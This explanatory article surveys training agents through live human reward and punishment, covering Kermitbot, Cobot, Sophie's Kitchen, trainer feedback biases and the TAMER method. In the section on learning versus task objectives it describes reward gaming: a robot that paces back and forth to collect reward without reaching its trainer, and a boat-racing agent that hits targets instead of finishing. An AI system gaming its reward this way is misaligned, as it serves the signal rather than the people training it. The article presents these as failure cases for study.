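# Training agents by live human reward and punishment, and where it fails

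## How a person trains an agent by reward and punishment

In interactive shaping, a person trains a robot or computer program by watching it act and rewarding or punishing it as it goes. The person is called the trainer, and the robot or program is called the agent. The trainer gives feedback by pressing a key, clicking a mouse or saying "good" or "bad", and does not write code or steer the agent. Software turns each signal into a time-stamped positive or negative number, called the human reward, which the agent uses to choose its later actions. Interactive shaping is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do from numerical reward.

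The word "shaping" comes from research on animal learning. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, trace it to B. F. Skinner and use it in his sense, to mean training that reinforces closer and closer approximations to the target behaviour. Most of the reinforcement learning literature uses it more narrowly, to mean adding a signal to a reward that a programmer has already written. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, uses this narrower sense and treats methods that replace the programmed reward as a separate class. In the simplest form of interactive shaping, there is no programmed reward, and the agent learns about good and bad behaviour only from the trainer.

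### A training session

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, trained a simulated robot called Kermitbot. Kermitbot moves through a maze of 30 squares, one of which holds water. It moves about once every 800 milliseconds, and the shortest route from the start to the water takes 19 moves.

Each trainer first drove the robot to the water three times with the arrow keys, to get to know the task. Then the arrow keys stopped working and the robot chose its own moves. The trainer now gave reward with the slash key, which flashed the screen blue, and punishment with the "z" key, which flashed it red. An instruction video explained that several quick presses made a stronger signal than one, and that a small delay did no harm. The software counted each press as +1 or −1, but Knox and Stone did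 not tell the trainers this. They also let trainers choose their own strategy, such as rewarding every move they would have made themselves or saving reward for when the robot found the water. In the first of these maze experiments, the main session followed a practice round and ran until the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves, which is about four minutes. Trainers whose robots were in the faster half earned 25% more.

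When the robot reaches a junction and correctly moves left, the screen shows it in its new square, with wheel tracks behind it and its eyes pointing in the direction of the move. The trainer approves and presses the slash key to reward it. This takes a fraction of a second, and by then the robot may have started its next move, perhaps a bad one. The software therefore divides the reward among the moves made during a short period before the press, a step researchers call credit assignment. It then updates its estimate of how much reward each move brings. The robot uses the new estimate to choose its next move, and the trainer sees the result almost at once.

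Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) point out in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that feedback may refer to a single state or to a whole sequence of states. A trainer who presses the key as the robot leaves a long corridor may be judging its last move or its whole path through the corridor, and even measuring her reaction time exactly would not show which.

### States, rewards and values

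Reinforcement learning describes such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* is the agent's situation at a given step, which for Kermitbot is the square it occupies. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and Kermitbot can move up, down, left or right. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The maze is deterministic, so a move into an open square always succeeds and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Kermitbot's square is enough, but the state of a car on a hill would have to include its speed as well as its position.

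The agent's *policy*, written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. For Kermitbot, an arrow drawn on each of the maze's thirty squares would make a complete policy.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state. Usually a programmer writes this function, and its output is called the environment reward. A common choice for a maze is −1 for every move except the one that reaches the goal, which scores 0, so the shortest route earns the highest total. In interactive shaping, the trainer supplies the number instead. In their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone write the remaining problem as MDP\R, a Markov decision process without its reward function.

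The agent usually cares about more than the next reward. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present move, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose that over the last four moves of a session the trainer gives +1, then −1, then nothing, then two quick presses worth +2. With γ = 0.9 the return at the first of these moves is

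1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 2 = 1 − 0.9 + 0 + 1.458 = 1.558.

With γ = 1, the rewards would simply add up to 2. With γ = 0, the total would be 1, because only the immediate reward would count. An agent with γ = 0 is called *myopic*.

The choice of the discount factor γ can change what the agent does even when the trainer's signals stay the same. Suppose the left corridor at a junction brings +1 at once and nothing later, while the right corridor brings nothing at once and +3 on the next move. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the immediate reward and goes left, but one with γ = 0.9 goes right because 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 1. According to Knox and Stone's 2014 article, γ is rarely below 0.9 with programmed rewards, but most earlier projects with human trainers had set it lower. Several used 0.7 or 0.75, and Knox and Stone's own method, TAMER, used 0.

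These figures are not directly comparable, because γ applies per step and steps differ in length. One project in their list, a controller for a prosthetic limb, used γ = 0.99 with steps of 5 milliseconds. A reward one second away was therefore 200 steps away and counted for only about 0.134 of its full value. In Kermitbot's maze, a second is little more than one step, so the same γ would barely discount a reward one second away.

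*Value functions* give the agent's expected return. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there. Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. With the programmed maze reward and γ = 1, a robot that is three moves from the water and whose policy heads straight for it receives −1, −1 and 0, so V is −2. If the robot bumps into a wall first, it receives −1 and is still three moves away, so Q for that action is −3. If it steps backwards first, it receives −1 and is then four moves away, where V is −3, so Q is −4. An agent that knows Q picks the action with the highest value. For a myopic agent, Q is just the immediate reward, which makes the learning problem much easier.

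Tasks also differ in whether they end. In an *episodic* task, the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or failure state, and a new one begins. Reward from the new episode does not count towards actions in the old one. A *continuing* task never ends from the agent's point of view. Cobot, a software agent that lived among the users of a text-based online world called LambdaMOO, had a continuing task. Such tasks normally need γ below 1 to keep the return finite. A steady reward of +1 per move adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and infinite at γ = 1.

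The same maze can be set up as an episodic or a continuing task. Knox and Stone ran both versions, and in both the robot returned to the start after finding the water. The only difference was how the agent added up reward. In the episodic version the total ended when the robot reached the water, while in the continuing version reward kept accumulating after the robot returned to the start.

### What the trainer wants and what the agent maximizes

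The trainer wants Kermitbot to reach the water quickly, but the software has no access to that wish. In Knox and Stone's 2009 statement of the problem, the agent receives a stream of states, a chance to act in each, and occasional positive or negative numbers that correlate with the trainer's assessment of its recent behaviour. From these it must find the best policy, as judged by a performance measure it cannot compute.

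A designer has to give the agent an objective it can compute. Knox and Stone (2014) call this the *learning objective* and distinguish it from the *task objective*, which is what the trainer wants done. A natural learning objective is the expected sum of future human reward. How well the agent maximizes that sum has to be judged separately from how well it then does the trainer's task.

In their example, a trainer wants a robot to come to her, so she rewards each step toward her and withholds reward for the rest. Suppose the robot starts five steps away, the episode ends when it arrives, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). Walking straight to her earns a total of 5. If the robot instead alternates between stepping back and stepping forward, it earns +1 on every second move for as long as she keeps to her rule. After twelve moves it has earned 6 without arriving, so the pacing robot does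 better on the learning objective. The algorithm has made no error, and the trainer has rewarded only steps in the right direction, but her way of giving reward does not suit an agent that maximizes total reward.

Programmed rewards can go wrong in a similar way. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi recount the case of a boat-racing agent that learned it could score most by hitting targets along the track instead of heading for the finish. In that case the designer can rewrite the reward function and run the training again. With a live trainer, the reward function is in a person's head, and the designer mainly controls how the software uses the signals. Knox and Stone argue that designers should choose a learning objective that suits the reward people naturally give, and not count on people to fit their reward to the algorithm. They grant that trainers can take instruction and seem to adapt to the agent,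 so experiments are needed to show how far their argument holds.

The distinction also helps diagnose failures. A trained robot may wander because it is failing to maximize its learning objective, in which case more computation should help, or because it is maximizing an unsuitable objective well, in which case more computation can make its behavior worse. To tell these apart, experimenters need a task objective they can measure, which is why Knox and Stone told every trainer to get the robot to the water as fast as possible and then counted its moves. Outside the laboratory, only the trainer knows the task objective, and she may change it during training.

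### Why use a trainer at all

A reward function for a maze takes one line. For most real tasks, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe, the designer has to foresee the obstacles the agent could meet, settle the trade-offs between competing goals, and repeatedly test and rewrite the function. For some tasks, a reward is almost impossible to program. Cobot's users could judge what they liked, and a patient can judge how a prosthetic arm should move for them, but they probably could not write these preferences as a formula. Interactive shaping requires only their judgement, which they give through an interface that stays the same from task to task.

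In 2009, Knox and Stone also wanted agents to learn with less trial and error. A self-driving car, for example, should not have to hit road barriers to learn to avoid them, and a person who can foresee the consequences of an action can give feedback on it immediately. In the two domains they tested, agents reached a good policy in fewer trials with a trainer than alone. They also expected agents trained this way to handle more complex tasks than agents learning alone could, but they did not test this in that paper.

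An alternative is learning from demonstration, in which a person performs the task and the agent imitates the recorded actions. This requires someone who can do the task. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) contrasts performing a task with judging it. Few people can fly a helicopter, even in simulation, and a robot may have more joints than a hand-held controller can manage, yet an onlooker can often tell whether the flight or the movement went well. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) also recommends live numerical feedback when expert demonstrations are difficult or impossible to get. In that study the trainers attempted the task themselves, and Zhang and colleagues report that the trained agent outperformed them. This result comes from a single system, but it shows that an agent can become better at a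 task than its trainer.

A key press carries less information than a demonstration, though. At a four-way junction, a demonstrated move identifies the right action, while a punishment only rules out one of the four. But the trainer can see what the agent has learned while she is still teaching it, and focus on what it gets wrong. Knox and Stone speculate that giving reward also takes less expertise and concentration than demonstrating.

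### Three readings of a key press

The software still needs a rule for interpreting each key press. Researchers have proposed several, and Zhang and colleagues compare the main ones. Suppose the trainer presses the reward key when Kermitbot turns left at a junction. The agent can treat the press as a quantity to maximize, with a left turn there worth +1. It can treat the press as evidence that left is the correct action, which may be mistaken and which later feedback can confirm or outweigh. Or it can treat the press as a judgement that the turn was better than what the robot had been doing at that junction.

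Early in training, a single press pushes the agent towards turning left under all three readings. Once the robot has turned left correctly fifty times and the trainer, satisfied, stops pressing, the readings have different effects. An agent that maximizes reward and counts silence as a reward of 0 lowers its estimate of the left turn's value. An agent that counts presses as votes has fifty in favour of turning left, so it continues to do so. An agent that reads feedback as relative to its current behaviour should predict the silence, because another left turn is no longer an improvement.

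## What human trainers send and when they send it

Cobot, an agent in the online community LambdaMOO, provides an early record of how unpaid people use reward and punishment over months. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes LambdaMOO as a chat community whose users move through the rooms of an imaginary mansion. Users talk and also type verbs to perform actions, such as hugging or comforting each other. Cobot logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty people. For its first months it only responded to others, for instance by answering questions about who talked to whom. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that users interacted with it more than with almost anything else in that world, human or artificial.

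### Many trainers, little feedback

In May 2000, Isbell and colleagues let Cobot act on its own initiative. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. Four started a topic of conversation, and two started a "roll call", a local game in which someone announces a complaint and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot could also comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or stay silent.

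Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. The software also counted verbs that users already exchanged, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them less weight. It credited all feedback to Cobot's most recent action. This caused some errors, because Cobot still answered questions, and a user who rewarded a good answer was in effect rewarding the latest roll call. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and acted on a mixture of the policies of those present, which kept a few keen trainers from deciding its behaviour for everyone.

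Over five months, 254 users gave Cobot 3,171 rewards and punishments. Of these users, 218 gave 20 or fewer, and only 15 gave 50 or more. One person, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. For most users, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to a random choice among the nine actions. But for User M it chose roll calls with probability 0.99, and for User S, another dedicated trainer, it chose social comments with probability 0.38, against 0.11 by chance. When either of them entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards what that person had rewarded. A few users' preferences depended on the situation. User O, for example, seemed to dislike roll calls most when there had already been several.

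Cobot's average reward per action fell as it learned. With a programmed reward, that would normally mean that the agent was getting worse, but here it was a poor sign of how well Cobot was doing. The total amount of feedback, counting rewards and punishments alike, also fell, including for Users M and S, whose preferences Cobot had learned well. Isbell and colleagues conclude that satisfied users see no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake. They add that tastes drift and that LambdaMOO's users prize novelty, so an amusing routine can become irritating. The logs don't show which of these causes applied to any one person. User M, for example, may have been content or merely tired of training.

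### Rewarding what the agent has not yet done

Cobot's designers assumed that a reward refers to something the agent has already done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested this assumption with a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. Eighteen people trained a virtual robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. She could turn left or right, pick things up, put them down, and use one object on another. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states.

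The trainer sent a message by dragging the mouse up to make a green box or down to make a red one. The size of the box set a number between −1 and 1. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state and updates its estimates after every step. A few disasters, such as putting the eggs in the oven, also brought a programmed reward of −1 and restarted the task. All but one of the trainers taught Sophie to bake.

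A trainer could start the drag on a particular object to show that the message was about that object. The instructions described every message as feedback, and the learning algorithm treated it as feedback on the last action, whichever object the trainer had clicked. Thomaz and colleagues recorded the clicks only to find out what people meant. If people had meant feedback, they would have clicked on the object Sophie had just used, but 8 of the 18 trainers gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to that object.

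A narrower test gave clearer evidence by looking at positive messages about the empty bowl or tray, sent while Sophie faced it on the shelf. Both objects start on the shelf and the recipe never returns them there empty, so such a message makes sense only as a suggestion to pick the object up. Fifteen of the 18 trainers sent one. In interviews, several confirmed that they had been pointing at the object they wanted Sophie to use next, although others said they had not understood what object rewards were for. Clicking on an object resembles pointing, so the interface may have encouraged this use. The result does not show how often people reward actions in advance when they have only a plain reward key.

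These anticipatory rewards can teach the opposite of what the trainer means. If Sophie has just put the empty bowl back on the shelf and the trainer rewards the bowl to get Sophie to pick it up again, Q-learning raises the value of putting it back. Punishment can come early too. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* starts from cases in which an onlooker reacts sharply to a child or a dog before it has done anything wrong, because the onlooker can see what is about to happen. The paper proposes letting a robot learn from such warnings, so that it can learn to avoid an accident without first causing one.

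Thomaz and Breazeal addressed this by adding a separate channel for guidance. In a second version of the game, the left mouse button still sent feedback, while the right button drew a yellow square around an object to direct Sophie's attention to it. Before each action, the agent waited 1.5 seconds for such a signal. If one came, the agent chose at random among the actions involving that object. Otherwise it used its Q-values as before.

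Ordinary players with the guidance button needed an average of 14.6 attempts at the task to train Sophie, against 28.5 for players with feedback alone. The number of actions fell from 816 to 368, and the number of failed attempts from 18.9 to 11.8. Their agents also visited about half as many states, so they spent less time on kitchen arrangements that did not lead to the goal. Part of this gain must come from the guidance itself, which directly narrows the choice of action. The comparison does not show how much came from cleaner feedback, but it does show that trainers had useful information they could not give through a single reward channel.

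### More reward than punishment

Trainers in the first kitchen experiment also gave much more reward than punishment. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's messages were positive. Thomaz and colleagues at first attributed this to Sophie's progress, since an agent that behaves better earns more praise. They then found that most trainers were already sending more positive than negative messages in the first quarter of each session, long before Sophie could bake anything. Knox and Stone, citing Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 account of the experiment, give the number as 16 out of 18 trainers.

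Knox and Stone checked the pattern in logs from two of their earlier projects. In one, 27 people trained agents to play Tetris, and in the other, 19 people trained agents on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to get out of a valley. Over a whole session, 45 of these 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, and the remaining one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents cleared fewer than ten lines a game gave more reward than punishment, though many of those agents averaged less than one line.

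The kitchen figures count messages regardless of their size, while Knox and Stone added up the values of the feedback. A trainer who presses the reward key three times for each good move and the punishment key once for each bad one has a strongly positive total even if half the moves were bad. The bias appears under both measures, though, and the Tetris results make it hard to attribute to the agents' success.

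Thomaz and colleagues offered two other explanations. People may treat the agent as a social being that needs encouragement, or may feel bad about punishing it. Several trainers said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. A later experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal also provides some support. When trainers had a separate button for encouragement, they used the feedback channel less for that purpose, so at least some of the positive messages had been meant to motivate Sophie rather than to judge an action.

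The other explanation is that punishment seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent may lower its estimate of an action's value without visibly changing what it does next, and a trainer who sees no reaction may stop punishing it. Thomaz and colleagues proposed testing this by having Sophie undo its last action after negative feedback, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up.

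In their maze experiments, Knox and Stone randomly assigned trainers to agents with different discount factors. All ten trainers of myopic agents (γ = 0) gave mostly positive reward, while most trainers of agents with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative reward. One man whose agent had γ = 0.9 wrote afterwards that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. His case is the reverse of the one Thomaz and colleagues had in mind, but it fits the same rule that people use the key that seems to get results.

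Trainers are therefore not equally positive with every agent. The figure of 45 out of 46 comes only from people training the Tetris and mountain car agents, which were both myopic. A positive balance of feedback is harmless for those agents, but it can lead an agent with a high discount factor to circle for reward and never reach its goal. Some of the maze trainers may have turned to punishment because they saw this happening.

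Trainers may also express disapproval by doing nothing. Someone who rewards good moves and doesn't respond to bad ones will produce an entirely positive log, even if she dislikes most of what she sees. The kitchen figures and the pooled totals count only the feedback that people sent, so they don't show how common this is.

### Delay and strength

To allow for the trainer's reaction time, Kermitbot's software treated each press as feedback on something 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. Knox and Stone chose this range as a setting. It is not a measure of how quickly their trainers reacted, and a person who stops to think about a move may well take longer.

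How much the delay matters depends on how fast the agent acts. Cobot acted only every few minutes, so a reaction time of half a second made no difference. Kermitbot moves slowly enough for a quick trainer to respond before its next move, but too fast for a hesitant trainer. The problem is much greater for the prosthetic arm controller on Knox and Stone's list, which Pilarski and colleagues trained in 2011, because it worked in steps of 5 milliseconds. At the delays assumed for Kermitbot, the controller would take 30 to 80 further steps before the user's response to a movement arrived, so a single press could hardly be a judgment on a single step.

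Anticipatory reward comes before the action it refers to. Spreading each reward over the agent's recent moves therefore credits the wrong moves, even if the designer has estimated the trainer's reaction time accurately.

The strength of a trainer's feedback is also hard to interpret. In the kitchen, trainers set it by the size of the box, but if they sent two messages during one step, the agent received only the later one. Kermitbot's trainers could express a stronger opinion only by pressing faster, and two quick presses could mean either that the last move was very good or that the last two moves were good. Cobot's software also added up repeated signals. User M's feedback came to about 1.02 units for each action judged, and User S's to about 1.54, so even among dedicated trainers some repeated themselves more than others. Such records don't show whether a more emphatic trainer cares more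 about the behaviour or just tends to give stronger feedback.

### Silence

A trainer who gives no signal after an agent acts may be satisfied, deliberately withholding praise, looking away, or unable to decide. Cobot's most dedicated users gave less feedback as its behaviour came to match their wishes. Thomaz and colleagues expected feedback to fall in Sophie's kitchen too, but it rose over the first three quarters of the session, until many trainers were giving about one reward per action. The average was 0.77. In interviews, trainers said they gave more feedback because they had come to realize it was helping, even when Sophie showed no immediate response.

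The kitchen trainers had one agent to teach in a limited session and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well it baked, whereas Cobot's users came and went over five months and had other people to talk to. Early in the kitchen sessions, a missing signal often came from a trainer who was not yet sure that feedback did anything, while late in the LambdaMOO study it often came from someone who already had what she wanted. A rule for interpreting missing signals that fits one setting would therefore give wrong interpretations in the other.

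Designers still have to choose a rule for handling silence, and Knox and Stone used more than one even within their 2014 article. They excluded from their analysis any maze trainer who gave fewer than two signals per 100 steps, because they considered that person not to be following the instructions. For the remaining trainers, the software included every unrewarded move in its model of the trainer with a value of 0, treating silence as a neutral judgement. In their mountain car analysis, the model learned only from moves that had received some reward. This avoids mistaking a satisfied trainer for an indifferent one, but the model learns nothing from a trainer's disapproval if she expresses it only by withholding reward.

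## The TAMER method of modelling the trainer's reward

Cobot and Sophie learned from human reward with algorithms designed for programmed reward. An agent using Knox and Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) instead learns to predict how much reward the trainer would give for each action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone first tested the method on Tetris in *TAMER* (2008), where their agent cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game. Their 2009 paper extended it to tasks in which the agent acts too fast for a trainer to judge each action separately.

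*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) sets out two assumptions behind the method. The first is that trainers consider a move's consequences before judging it, so their feedback contains their full opinion of the move. The second is that feedback is delayed only by the time trainers take to decide and press the key. If both hold, a reward is a label on something the agent has just done, much like the label "spam" on an email. The agent can then learn by regression, the standard way of fitting a function to labelled examples. People do not always give feedback like this. For example, some trainers rewarded Sophie's bowl in advance.

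Knox and Stone write H(s, a) for the reward the trainer would give for action a in state s. The agent cannot observe H, so it learns an estimate, Ĥ(s, a), called the human reward model. The software has three modules: one divides each reward among recent actions, one fits Ĥ to the result, and one chooses the next action.

### Dividing a key press among recent actions

The credit assignment module starts from a guess about how long trainers take to respond. The designer expresses the guess as a probability density f over delays. Suppose a time step began tᵢ seconds before the key press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it. Its share of the credit is the probability that the delay falls between those two times:

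cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

The shares of all recent steps add up to 1. This calculation assumes that every press is a comment on exactly one step, though which step is uncertain. Knox and Stone concede that trainers will sometimes mean more than one step, but they expect this error to do little harm because the credit is spread over several steps anyway. They always set f to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, since experiments on response times suggest that people cannot react faster.

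For example, suppose an agent acts every 0.2 seconds and the feedback delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The density is 1/0.6 over that range, so a step entirely within it gets 0.2/0.6, or one third, of the credit. The trainer presses the reward key, worth +1, just as step D ends, and presses it again 0.2 seconds later.

| Step | Time before the first press | Share of the first press | Label after one press | Label after both presses |
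|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 to 0.6 s | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.6 to 0.4 s | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 0.4 to 0.2 s | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| D | 0.2 to 0 s | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Step D gets nothing from the first press because the trainer had no time to react to it. By the second press, step D is old enough to count, but step A is too old. Presses rarely coincide with the end of a step. If the first press had come halfway through a step, four steps would have received 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6 of it.

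### Fitting the reward model

Once a step is too old to receive more credit, its label is final and the agent can learn from it. In the simplest case, Ĥ stores one number for each action in each state. The agent moves that number part of the way towards the label:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α × (label − Ĥ(s, a))

The step size α determines how far each estimate moves toward its label. With α = 0.1 and all estimates starting at 0, the estimate for step B rises to 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.067, and the estimate for step A rises to about 0.033. If the estimate for step B had started at 0.4, the same label would raise it by only about 0.027, to about 0.427.

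A table of separate numbers is no use in Tetris, because the same board seldom comes up twice. Knox and Stone used a linear model in both of their 2009 studies. It describes each state and action by a list of features and predicts reward as a weighted sum of those features. An update changes the weights, so feedback on one board also affects predictions for similar boards.

The 2009 algorithm also made a single update for each reward, rather than one for each label. It compared the reward h with the credit-weighted average of its predictions for the recent steps, and corrected the weights according to the error

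h − Σ cᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

When no reward arrived, it made no update, because the trainer might have looked away or stopped training altogether.

The agent's choice depends only on how the model ranks the actions within each state, not on the size of the predictions. If a trainer would give +2 for turning left and −1 for turning right, a model that predicts 0.2 and −0.1 leads to the same choice. The agent can therefore behave well long before its model matches the trainer's actual rewards. Knox and Stone also expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they recommended learning methods that keep adjusting to new labels over methods that settle on a fixed answer.

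### Choosing the next action

The third module compares the predictions for all the actions available in the current state and takes the action with the highest one. The whole cycle, following the version in Knox and Stone's 2014 article but with myopic choice, looks like this:

```
at every time step:
    for each reward h received since the last step:
        for each recent step i:
            label_i ← label_i + c_i × h
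    for each step i now too old for more credit:
        Ĥ(s_i, a_i) ← Ĥ(s_i, a_i) + α × (label_i − Ĥ(s_i, a_i))
    observe the state s
    take the action a with the highest Ĥ(s, a)
    store (s, a) with label 0
```

Reinforcement learning agents normally take some actions at random to discover better ones. Almost all TAMER agents do not, because the trainer can direct the search. If the agent favours a bad move, she punishes it until the move's predicted reward drops below that of another move, which the agent then tries. This does not work for actions the trainer has not thought of or cannot evaluate, so Knox and Stone recommend adding some exploration in those cases.

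TAMER also depends on the trainer's willingness to punish. Suppose she once rewarded a mediocre move and now withholds reward, but doesn't punish, when the agent repeats it. The predicted reward for that move stays above zero while the untried moves stay at zero, so the agent keeps choosing it. Since most trainers of myopic agents give far more reward than punishment, this could happen fairly often.

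### Why this learns quickly, and what it costs

Choosing actions by predicted reward is the same as myopic reinforcement learning, where γ = 0. Q(s, a) is then just the immediate reward, which Ĥ already predicts, so a TAMER agent's reward model also serves as its value function.

This removes the slowest part of reinforcement learning. With a programmed reward of −1 per move, Kermitbot can judge its first move only by what happens up to 19 moves later. Its estimate for that move depends on its estimates for squares further on, which are still changing. With TAMER, the trainer looks ahead and gives the robot her verdict on its first move in about a second. The remaining problem is supervised learning, for which researchers have better-developed tools for choosing and testing models.

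This makes more work for the trainer. Suppose she presses the reward key only when Kermitbot reaches the water. An agent with a high γ could work backwards from that reward and find the route. A TAMER agent would learn only that the last move or so was good, and still wander through the rest of the maze. So she has to teach the right move at every square, including squares the robot should never have entered. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, call this micromanagement. They accepted it because agents that seek long-term reward are easier on the trainer "when they work" but harder to design, and TAMER still did better on many complex tasks at the time.

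The other drawback appears when the environment changes. A finished reward model contains the trainer's preferred move for each situation, but not the goal behind those moves. If someone blocks a corridor on Kermitbot's route, the goal "reach the water in as few moves as possible" still applies, and an agent that had learned it could plan a detour. A TAMER agent would keep driving into the obstacle until the trainer punished it. It also cannot find a shortcut that the trainer does not know about. Knox and Stone later built VI-TAMER, which uses the same kind of reward model to plan ahead, partly to see whether an agent could learn the goal itself.

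### Tetris and mountain car

Knox and Stone's 2009 studies tested TAMER at two speeds. In their version of Tetris, an action is the final placement of a falling piece. The agent made less than one placement per second, so trainers could judge each one and the software did not need to divide credit for a reward among several placements. Nine people trained agents, and the results come from their third run, after two practice runs. Knox and Stone estimated that trainers without a computer science background spent about 10 minutes practising and about 15 on the experiment itself. At least a quarter of the trainers in each study could not program.

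By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned without a trainer:

| Method | Lines cleared at game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
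| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER was far ahead after three games but far behind after several thousand. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent play any better. Part of the early lead also came from the trainers' experience, which the table does not count. Each agent started from scratch in the third run, but its trainer had already practised on two other agents and knew how Tetris works before training any of them.

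The mountain car study tested a much faster task. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, so the software had to divide each reward among several recent actions, assuming that the trainer responded after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two with agents that learned from a programmed reward through Sarsa(λ), an algorithm known to do well on this task. They tuned one Sarsa agent for the best total reward over 3 episodes and another for the best total over 20.

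Throughout the run, the TAMER agents on average reached the top of the hill sooner than the agent tuned for 3 episodes. They also beat the agent tuned for 20 episodes in the first five episodes and roughly matched it after that. Results varied widely between trainers. Agents trained by the best five people consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the agent tuned for 20 episodes. Technical background did not explain these differences, since the four trainers who had not studied computer science did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better.

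Sarsa's episode counts also leave out tuning. Knox and Stone searched for good settings over fifty or more rounds, each of which needed test runs. Those runs are easy to repeat in a simulator, and someone with a programmed reward and plenty of time would do better to let the agent learn alone. The two studies support TAMER where each trial is expensive or where nobody can write the reward function.

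### Five behaviours on a physical robot

The 2013 robot study tested whether one trainer, Knox himself, could teach the same agent quite different behaviours by changing only his feedback. A motion-capture system gave the wheeled robot, Nexi, its distance and angle to an object that Knox could carry around. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. Knox gave feedback with a presentation remote that had one button for +1 and another for −1.

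For Nexi, Knox and colleagues replaced the linear model with nearest-neighbour regression. To predict the reward for moving forward, the robot looked up the most similar situations in which it had moved forward before and averaged their labels. With 30 past examples, it used the nearest five. It also scaled down each label according to how different the old situation was, so that a few early punishments for an action would not make it avoid that action in very different situations.

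Knox taught Nexi to go to the object, keep a conversational distance from it, turn away from it, turn from side to side unless the object was in front of it (a "toy tantrum"), and move as though the object were a magnet repelling Nexi from behind. Going to the object took 27.3 minutes of active training, and the other four behaviours took 4.7 to 9.5 minutes each. By then Knox had a better teaching strategy and half a day more practice, so the shorter times don't mean these behaviours were easier.

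Nearly all the failed sessions came from mismatches between what Knox saw and what the software recorded. When the object left the cameras' range, Nexi kept acting on the object's last known position, while Knox judged Nexi's moves by the object's actual position. This problem was fixed with an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and the next four behaviours succeeded in consecutive sessions. Nexi was also slow to start moving when it changed actions, so Knox could easily reward the action he saw while the software was already recording another.

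Credit assignment could not correct this confusion, even with an accurate estimate of Knox's reaction time. The software credited each press to what Nexi had been doing 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so the credit for a press half a second after Nexi switched actions would be split equally between the old action and the new one. Knox and colleagues made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, long enough for a person to recognize and judge it. They also had Nexi repeat its previous action when two actions had equal predictions.

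The study had no other trainers, no comparison algorithm and no numerical score for the finished behaviours. It does show that a person can teach a real robot several behaviours with the same program, since the code was the same for following the object and fleeing from it. By then, researchers had also used TAMER in simulation for pole balancing, a soccer game and a grid world.

### Deep TAMER

The designer of the Nexi task chose the two numbers that made up its state. Warnell and colleagues wanted an agent to learn from images, where the state is tens of thousands of pixel values and nobody has picked out the important features. Their method, Deep TAMER, keeps the three modules but represents Ĥ with a deep neural network. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, rolls the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins.

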